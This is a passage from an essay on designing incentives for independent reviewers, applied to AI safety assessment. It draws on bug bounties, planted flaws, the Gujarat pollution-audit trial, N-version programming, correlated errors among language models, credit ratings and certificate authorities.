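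The auction therefore works best when hunters often find the same flaws, and Ozment acknowledged that a rising reward may be useless if they don't. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. In the versions that ordinary users run, a second person independently reported 8.6% of the flaws in Chromium and 9.3% of those in Firefox. At those rates, a hunter could often wait for a higher reward without losing it to someone else, while users stayed exposed. The true risk of waiting may be higher, because companies fix reported flaws, which leaves less time for someone else to find them.

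Hunters also have to learn how a product works before they can find flaws in it. Ozment therefore recommended a high starting reward to attract them, and a promise to keep the auction open for a minimum time or until the company had paid out a minimum amount. A third party would hold the promised money. Maillart and colleagues point out that companies would struggle to choose the starting reward and the rate of increase, because they don't know how much work it takes to find a flaw, how many hunters are competing or how often their findings overlap.

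### Contests that share a prize pool

Some platforms run contests that split a fixed pool among everyone who finds a valid flaw, with each person getting less if others find the same flaw. Code4rena used this method for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* reported in 2026 that Code4rena planned to shut down, so its payout formula is mainly useful as a well-documented example.

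According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, each of *n* people who found the same high-risk flaw received 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / *n* shares of the pool. The person whose report the platform selected for publication got 30% more. The table assumes that a share is worth $500, but its actual value depended on the size of the pool and the number of other findings.

| People who find the flaw | Shares for each | Payment for each | Payment for the selected report | All finders' shares, without the bonus |
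|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $5,000 | $6,500 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.25 | $2,125 | $2,763 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | $1,204 | $1,565 | 7.23 |

A person who finds the flaw alone always gets the bonus, and so receives $6,500.

Excluding the bonus, a hunter earns about four times as much for a flaw that nobody else finds as for one that two others also find. If one of the three finders, chosen at random, got the whole prize, the unique flaw would earn three times as much on average. The contest therefore gives hunters a somewhat stronger reason to look where others don't, which is what a client wants from people checking a reviewer's work.

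The shrinking total is also meant to discourage people from submitting the same finding from several accounts, which Electisec, a security firm, says Code4rena's early contests allowed. Under the formula, someone who finds a flaw alone and reports it from two accounts gets 8.5 shares instead of 10. But if one other person has also found the flaw, reporting it from two accounts earns 4.82 shares in total, instead of 4.25 from one.

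HackenProof, another contest platform, uses 0.9 instead of 0.85, as does CodeHawks for low-risk flaws. The formula in Cantina's *Scoring System* would reward submitting the same flaw from extra accounts, because two finders would get about 5.6 points each, or 11.1 in total, compared with 10 for a lone finder. But its worked examples give two finders 4.5 points each, which matches HackenProof's formula.

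Contests give hunters little reason to report early, since a later report of the same flaw earns as much. Late reporting is harmless if nobody uses the product yet, but dangerous if people already do. To encourage prompt reporting, Code4rena made an exception for critical flaws in live systems and paid only for reports of them that met special conditions.

### Making a reviewer pay for missed flaws

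To discipline an appointed reviewer, a client can offer a bounty and make the reviewer forfeit a sum *F* whenever a bounty hunter finds a flaw that the review missed. The hunters then serve as the second supervisor in Kofman and Lawarrée's model, who exposes the first supervisor's false report.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. A careful review costs the reviewer $20,000 more than a careless one and raises the chance of finding the flaw from 40% to 80%. Hunters find half of the flaws that the reviewer missed. A careless reviewer forfeits *F* 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), and a careful one 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). Care saves the reviewer 0.1 × *F* on average, so it is worth the extra $20,000 only if *F* is more than $200,000.

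In general, *F* must exceed the cost of the extra effort divided by the product of the chance that a flaw exists, the improvement in detection, and the share of missed flaws that hunters find. If hunters mostly find easy flaws that the reviewer would have caught anyway, that share might be 5% instead of 50%, and *F* would have to exceed $2 million. No forfeit would work for flaws that hunters cannot look for, such as those in a model that a company uses only internally.

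A forfeit large enough to prevent carelessness may be far too small to prevent bribery. If a reviewer who hides a flaw has a 50% chance of exposure, a $200,000 forfeit costs them $100,000 on average. A developer with $10 million at stake could offer much more than that. The forfeit would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh a bribe of the full $10 million.

#### Would reviewers still take the job?

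Penalties of this size might drive reviewers away. A $200,000 forfeit would cost even a careful reviewer $10,000 on average, so the fee would have to cover that as well as the extra work. A large firm could absorb an occasional loss, but a small one might go bankrupt, leaving the client with fewer reviewers to choose from. Insurance would help small firms, but it would also remove much of their reason to be careful unless the insurer checked their work.

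The client could instead pay the reviewer an extra $200,000 only if no missed flaw turns up within a year. But a careful reviewer would collect this bonus 95% of the time, so the client would spend $190,000 on average to get $20,000 worth of extra effort. Rewarding discoveries would be cheaper. Careful work raises the reviewer's chance of finding a flaw from 20% to 40%, so a bonus of just over $100,000 for a find is enough to make careful work worthwhile, and it costs the client about $40,000 on average. However, paying the reviewer partly for finds would create the same incentive to exaggerate that a bounty hunter has.

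Penalties can also make a reviewer report too much. If mentioning a flaw is enough to avoid the forfeit, the reviewer is safest listing every suspicion. Suppose a false alarm costs the reviewer $5,000 in extra work and lost reputation, and missing a real flaw costs $100,000 on average. The reviewer will then report anything with more than about a 5% chance of being real. Counting only reproducible findings would prevent this but would exclude warnings that are hard to prove.

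### Planting flaws to test diligence

A client can catch a careless reviewer by planting flaws, without waiting for bounty hunters to find what the reviewer missed. Suppose the client hides ten flaws in a test copy of the system, and a careful reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, while a careless reviewer has a 40% chance. If a reviewer must find at least six flaws to pass, a careful reviewer passes about 97% of the time and a careless one about 17%.

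Planted flaws also allow much smaller penalties. If the reviewer loses $5,000 for each planted flaw missed, a careful reviewer loses $10,000 on average and a careless one $30,000. The difference equals the $20,000 cost of careful work, so a penalty slightly above $5,000 makes careful work worthwhile. The reviewer can lose at most about $50,000, compared with more than $200,000 under the forfeit. However, the planted flaws must resemble real ones, or the reviewer will learn to look for the wrong things. Someone other than the developer should plant them, because a developer could tell a favoured reviewer where they are.

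Planted flaws can also motivate hunters, who may otherwise search a system that has no flaws to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting a flaw with its own prize, which guarantees that there is something to find. In the paper's model, one planted flaw is enough, because spending the whole planted-flaw budget on the one that is easiest to find attracts hunters most effectively.

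In one example, scaled up to dollars, a real flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and finding it is worth $200,000 to the company. Two hunters each have a cost between zero and $100,000 and a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. With a prize budget of $50,000, the company's average net gain is about $8,800 without a planted flaw and $11,100 with one. Planting stops being useful once the budget reaches about $94,000, because the reward for the real flaw can then attract enough effort by itself.

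The model treats searching as a single decision with a single cost, so anyone who looks for the planted flaw also looks for the real one. In practice, a hunter might find the easy planted flaw, collect the prize and stop looking. A company could reduce this risk by making the planted flaw harder to find, but fewer hunters would then take part.

A company can also use planted flaws to learn how many people are searching and how far they have got, which addresses a basic weakness of bounties. If nobody reports even an easy planted flaw, the company learns that hardly anyone looked. Gersbach and colleagues add that a company short of time could start with reports from hunters who found a planted flaw.

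Hunters need proof that a flaw was planted, because a company might otherwise relabel a real flaw as planted to pay a smaller prize, or claim to have planted one that never existed. The company can publish a cryptographic commitment to the planted flaw at the start, which nobody else can read until the company opens it and which the company can't change. A zero-knowledge proof would also show from the start that the flaw exists, without revealing where it is, but such proofs are still difficult to build for practical software.

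### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two independent reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate the total number of flaws when one reviewer finds more than the other. If A finds 20, B finds 15, and 10 are the same, the total is about 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together they find 25, which leaves about 5 that neither found.

This estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the system has 50 flaws, and two reviewers find 20 and 15 of them. If their findings were independent, they would have about 6 flaws in common. If they have 10 in common instead, because both found the obvious ones, the formula gives a total of 30, and the client expects 5 remaining flaws when there are 25. Specialisation makes the estimate too high. If one reviewer looks mainly for data leaks and the other for dangerous advice, they might have only 2 flaws in common, and the formula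 would give a total of 150.

Chance also matters when the numbers are small. With 8 shared flaws instead of 10, the estimate of unseen flaws rises from 5 to between 10 and 11. The estimate is better treated as a warning than as a count. A small overlap suggests that many flaws remain to be found, but there may still be many even when the overlap is large.

The low rates of rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox don't necessarily mean that a huge number of flaws remain, because the formula doesn't fit an ordinary bounty. Companies fix flaws while hunters are still searching, and people who know that a flaw is already public have no reason to report it. Contests that pay for duplicates provide better data because everyone examines the same version over the same period. Even there, one person using several accounts would inflate the overlap and make the system look safer than it is.

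### How bounties can backfire

A bounty gives insiders a reason to create flaws. An engineer could plant one, tell an outside partner where to find it, and split the reward. Ozment noted that a competitor could already bribe an engineer to sabotage a product, but that a bounty makes this kind of fraud easier. He suggested legal penalties and undercover tests in which security staff pose as corrupt hunters, though he doubted these would eliminate the risk.

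The company can also cheat. In a rising auction, it could plant a flaw and have an accomplice report it whenever the reward got too high. It could also use an accomplice to claim the money it had promised to hunters. Ozment thought most companies would avoid this because each report makes their product look less secure, but he saw no real defence against a company that had stopped caring about its reputation. A trusted third party could at least stop the company from rejecting valid reports to save money.

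Hunters might agree to hold back their findings until a rising reward reaches a certain level. Ozment's remedy was to keep the number of participants secret, so that no group could be sure it included everyone. With a forfeit in place, the reviewer could also pay a hunter to stay silent. A reviewer facing a $200,000 penalty would gladly pay $50,000 to a hunter whose bounty was $20,000. The client could prevent this by giving the forfeited money to the hunter, who would then have little reason to accept less.

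Selling to attackers is harder to prevent. Schechter argued that a hunter will report a flaw if the bounty is higher than a criminal's offer, but Ozment pointed out that the hunter can collect the bounty and then sell the flaw to someone who wants to use it before the company fixes it. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if an attack appears before the fix. Suppose the company would withhold $5,000, and an attack following a sale has a 30% chance of being discovered in time. Selling would then cost the hunter $1,500 on average, so a criminal's offer of $2,000 would still be profitable.

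Matching every criminal offer would be expensive, because a flaw has no single market price. Casey Ellis argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) that a flaw's value depends on what a particular buyer can do with it, and falls over time and as the risk of someone else finding it grows. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarises a model in which price alone does not determine whether attackers or defenders obtain flaws. In that model, bounties are especially useful for less mature software, but better tools for finding flaws are a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stockpiles.

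### Predictions that records can test

The best-supported prediction is that hunters lose interest in older programmes. Maillart and colleagues examined 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that most discoveries came soon after launch. The rate then fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch, so the rate after ten weeks was about 40% of the rate after one. Later flaws earned higher rewards on average, but not enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one, and hunters moved to newer programmes. In Twitter's programme, however, the rate of discovery stayed almost constant.

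Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws found rose more than proportionally with the number of hunters in a programme, so these records don't support the idea that larger crowds make discoveries less likely. But the comparison can't show what a larger crowd would find in the same product, because a large, badly secured product would attract more hunters and also have more flaws to find. Researchers can also use programme records to measure whether higher rewards bring more reports.

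Other predictions depend on information missing from bounty records, such as how many hunters searched without success, how long successful hunters waited to report a flaw, and whether they also sold it. Planted flaws could help measure how many hunters search without success. Testing forfeits would require two groups of reviewers to examine systems with the same planted flaws, with only one group penalized for misses.

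## Experiments on independence, pay and shared blind spots

The closest experiment to such a test took place in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Other experiments have measured how often separate programmers, code inspectors and AI models make errors in the same places.

### Auditors who don't depend on the client

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factory normally hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, when proper measurements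 at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

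Near the end of the trial, the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old system so the researchers could measure how much those auditors misreported. For soot and dust, auditors had put 93% of the plants within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings, and honest measurement errors would not produce that cluster. An auditor who invents a passing figure without taking a sample is both captured and negligent, so the trial can't separate capture from negligence.

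Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings at plants under the old system were truly within the limit, while auditors reported that about 85% were. The new system cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

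Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

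Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

#### Which change did the work?

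Plants under the new system got all the changes at once, so comparing them with the other plants measures only the combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought some changes would do little alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors paid from a central fund would still have a reason to be lenient, because leniency would win them the next job. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover sampling would still make up figures. Without repeat readings, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money without changing anything, or share it with the plant.

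The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change that season could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence for the repeat readings. Auditors whose clients under the old system had just had a surprise visit began reporting more accurately at other plants under that system.

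The trial therefore supports the package as a whole, not a central fund or random assignment alone. It also doesn't support letting a company choose and hire two reviewers, because no plant did that. The engineering colleges acted as second reviewers for a fifth of the readings, but the plants neither chose nor paid them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

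### Programs that fail together

Better pay and random assignment can't help when honest reviewers miss the same flaws. The best-known experiment on shared mistakes tested N-version programming, a software engineering method from the 1970s. Several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The method works well only if the versions fail on different inputs.

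*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

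The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. The difference was 100.5 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

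Some pairs shared many more failures than the average pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have shared any failures in a million cases.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programmers were students with varied backgrounds, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. The most likely explanation is that some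 parts were difficult for almost everyone.

Extra versions still helped, but much less than they would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while three programs voting by majority failed on about 40. With independent failures, the majority vote would have failed on about one.

#### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment's programs were too small, that students had written them as classwork with too little testing, and that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

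In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested statistically whether failures were independent. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. On program quality, the critics had published no failure rates as low as those in the experiment they criticized. All the studies involved had used students.

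The most persuasive evidence in Knight and Leveson's reply is a NASA study of 20 program versions from four universities, which also found that the versions did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the study, and he and Knight both co-wrote the published paper, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces shared failures. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, nobody had compared strict and loose methods on the same problem. They claimed only that independence did not hold for the program they had studied, and said the result might not extend to others.

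The reply also includes data on how much voting helped in other experiments. In the NASA study, a single version failed 0.6% of the time and three voting versions failed 0.02% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Kelly, voting cut the failure rate only from 27% to 20%. Knight and Leveson note that Kelly may have picked test cases for their difficulty. If so, a small gain would be expected, because versions tend to fail together on hard cases.

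Experiments can't rule out extremely rare shared failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. American aviation rules, for example, allow critical airliner systems about one failure per billion hours. Two AI reviewers could likewise look independent on common flaws but share a blind spot for a rare and catastrophic one.

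### Where extra inspectors stopped helping

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) studied inspections at Lucent Technologies, where a team was building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of new code. Some pieces also went to a second, separate team. Nearly all the reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They read the code alone and then met to agree on a list of defects.

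Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two did, even though they spent more hours on the work. Dividing four reviewers into two separate pairs didn't help either.

Reviewers on the same team rarely found the same defects. In the typical inspection, no defect was on more than one reviewer's list before the meeting, so four people were probably not just finding the same defects as two. While reading alone, each member of a four-person team also found about as many defects as each member of a pair, so there is no sign that people in larger teams left the work to others, as they would in Diekmann's game.

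Porter and colleagues suggest that the meetings wasted some of the extra work. Larger teams threw out a higher share of the issues their members had raised, and some of those may have been real defects. A client can avoid this by collecting each reviewer's findings before the reviewers meet. Only 13 inspections used a single four-person team, so chance may also have hidden a real benefit, and the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that two reviewers are as good as four.

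Extra reviewers also produce more false alarms to sort through. Only 13% of the issues people raised while reading alone proved to be defects that affected how the program worked. Most of the others were matters of style or not problems at all.

The researchers wanted to estimate the number of undiscovered defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists, but could not because the lists often had nothing in common. A typical inspection found only about four defects, too few for such an estimate. The experiment therefore shows which teams found more defects, but not what share of the defects each team missed.

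The finding that one reviewer is not enough is based on only seven inspections, because the researchers stopped using single reviewers early to protect the product. Most of those inspections took place when teams were finding more defects than they did later, so the timing probably made single reviewers look better than they were. All the results come from one project, and few of the reviewers had much experience with its programming language. Two reviewers may be a sensible number for short pieces of ordinary code, but an AI system has many more kinds of flaw to look for.

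### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers cost little to add compared with human reviewers. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment again with writing many versions of one program. Developers also routinely use one AI model to check another's work. However, using several AI reviewers is better than using one only if they make different mistakes.

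In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
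| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because people also find some wrong answers more tempting than others. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies. Buying from two companies helped only a little, since models from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Two models sold under different names may also be almost the same. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

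A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews is too generous. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It also marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of them were probably unsuitable, so the 20% figure doesn't measure shared error alone. The result still shows that a client can infer little from 20 AI reviewers agreeing.

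A larger panel may not catch what a smaller one misses. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Agreement that strong might mean the official answer was wrong, but a client without an answer key couldn't tell whether the models were right or had made the same mistake.

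#### Choosing different models or better ones

A natural remedy for shared blind spots is to combine models from different families (groups of related models, such as successive versions from one developer). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 models from five families. They measured how often two models accept the same false claim, because a second reviewer fails to catch that kind of error. Most of their comparisons used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

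With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

Joint mistakes depend on both how often each model errs and how closely their errors are correlated. Suppose two AI reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept about 9.8% of false claims. If replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, that figure falls to 8.2%. If the correlation instead stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, it falls to 6.8%. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated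 errors, but in this example the correlation would have to rise above 0.46 before the more accurate pair jointly accepted more false claims than the pair from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. This adds evidence from frontier models, since many of the models on the older leaderboards are far behind those available now. A developer that reports approval by nine AI judges may have little more assurance than two separate opinions would give.

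#### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

A client can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. A client could similarly ask AI reviewers whether a log shows a data leak and, in a separate session, whether it shows none.

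The check misses consistent errors. If both models say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. Reviewers trained to answer consistently would pass however often they were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that both models accepted. Given one false and one true claim from this set, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of material, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would achieve 50%. People still need to check a sample of the answers on which the models agree.

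### What carries over to AI review

None of these experiments involved organisations assessing a frontier AI system, so their figures can't be used to predict how much a similar change would improve AI review. Some of the mechanisms are more likely than others to apply to it.

Gujarat's reform relied on repeatable measurements. An engineering college could return to the same chimney within weeks and get a comparable reading. A second tester can reproduce only some findings about AI systems, so a bonus for accuracy would reward only part of an AI reviewer's work and might draw effort away from the rest.

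A similar trial would also be hard to run because only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, whereas Gujarat had 473 plants to divide into groups. Researchers could instead randomise individual model releases or different parts of one assessment. Assessors would then often work under both sets of rules, as some did in Gujarat, making it easier to separate the effect of the rules from differences between assessors.

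Shared blind spots are likely to carry over to AI review, because they have appeared among students, who were not trying to please a client, and among AI models from competing companies. How large they will be is much less certain. Unlike students answering an exam question, reviewers searching an AI system for an unknown flaw can choose where to look, so they may spread out more. The inspectors at Lucent rarely found the same defects, even though they were reading the same code.

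Someone also has to act on honest reports. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those that faced closure or losing their electricity. An AI developer that can release a model regardless of what reviewers report has much less reason to change.

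## Field cases of several reviewers: credit ratings, web certificates and smart contracts

Three industries have relied on several outside reviewers for years. Rating agencies judge whether borrowers will repay their debts. Certificate authorities vouch for websites, and auditors check the authorities. Security firms audit smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. The records of these industries include failures that a short experiment would probably miss.

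### A third agency in credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a company is to repay its debts. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a company in default. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as "investment grade", and some pension funds are allowed to hold only these bonds. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, while investors read it for free. Rating agencies therefore have the same conflict of interest as an AI reviewer paid by the developer.

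Moody's and S&P dominated the American market until Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, began to expand. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Many policymakers expected competition to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this with data from 1995 to 2006 in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether S&P's and Moody's ratings got better or worse where Fitch's market share grew more. All three of their measures suggested the ratings got worse.

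Ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. An increase of 14 percentage points in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. Adjusting for each company's finances and for lasting differences between companies reduced the figure to one in nine and weakened the statistical evidence. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

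**Bond yields.** Investors demand a higher yield, or return, from a riskier bond, so yields should follow ratings closely if the ratings are informative. The link between ratings and yields was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high (31%) than where it was low (13%).

Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The data included fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

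#### How shopping turns extra reviewers into a risk

One way that extra reviewers can do harm is through reviewer shopping, in which a developer hires several reviewers and publishes only the most favourable report. Suppose honest, careful reviewers each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time, independently of one another. A developer that hires one reviewer has a 30% chance of getting a clean report on the flawed system. If it shops around, the chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 66% with three reviewers and 97% with ten. Reviewers who know their client shops around also have a reason to be lenient.

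Becker and Milbourn doubt that shopping explains their results. S&P and Moody's rated nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not avoid a bad rating from them by going to Fitch. Bonds that Fitch rated also tended to get slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, perhaps because disappointed companies wanted another opinion. This would make the two agencies' ratings look lower where Fitch was strong, but they were higher.

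They think it is more likely that agencies came to care less about their reputations. An agency that expects large profits for many years will risk annoying a client to protect its reputation. A new competitor reduces those future profits, so the reputation is worth less.

Shopping for favorable ratings is a greater danger with complex financial products, such as bundles of mortgages, than with ordinary companies. Becker and Milbourn explain that agencies can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts, but the issuer of a complex product can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. AI developers are in a similar position to these issuers. Outsiders can test a released chatbot, but they can't review a company's internal models or safety records without its cooperation.

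#### Objections to the finding

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found almost no relationship between Fitch's share and five measures of borrowing and profitability. Accounting data predicted defaults equally well whatever Fitch's share was, so Fitch had probably not just moved into industries that were hard to judge. They also tried to isolate the effect of competition by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares. Competition was again linked to higher ratings, but Becker and Milbourn advised against relying on the size of the estimates because they varied so much.

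The most direct challenge comes from *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015), which re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share on corporate ratings and found no evidence that competition inflated them. It is therefore unclear whether Fitch's growth caused the rise in ratings.

Results from other markets are mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency rating them. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. The effect of adding a reviewer may therefore depend on who it is and how the existing ones respond.

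Competition also seems to help among stock analysts, according to another study that Becker and Milbourn cite. Investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and the analysts' short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. Credit ratings, by contrast, are paid for by the bond issuers, and can take much longer to prove right or wrong because a bond may not mature for 20 years. AI developers likewise pay for reviews of their own systems, and reviews that concern rare disasters can also take a long time to prove right or wrong.

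Becker and Milbourn's study also measures the quality of each agency's ratings, not how much investors can learn from all of them together. Three slightly worse ratings might still be more informative than two good ones if investors see all three and the agencies make different mistakes.

### Why one bad certificate authority endangers everyone

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It does this using a digital certificate, which links the web address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each browser has a list of approved authorities and accepts certificates from any of them.

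Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority, a browser will also accept a false one from a careless authority that the bank has never dealt with. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, put the number of authorities a browser trusted in 2011 at about 600 and called each one a single point of failure. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be 45% a year. Adding authorities makes the system less safe because an attacker needs to break into only one.

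Auditors are supposed to keep the weakest certificate authorities up to standard, but they failed at DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and at Symantec, one of the largest in the world.

#### DigiNotar, 2011

In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar met a European standard for certificate authorities. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly audits. *Black Tulip*, a report for the security company Fox-IT by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), reconstructs the attack that followed. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and created the first false certificate on July 10. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all, because the intruder had tampered with logs that DigiNotar kept on the compromised servers.

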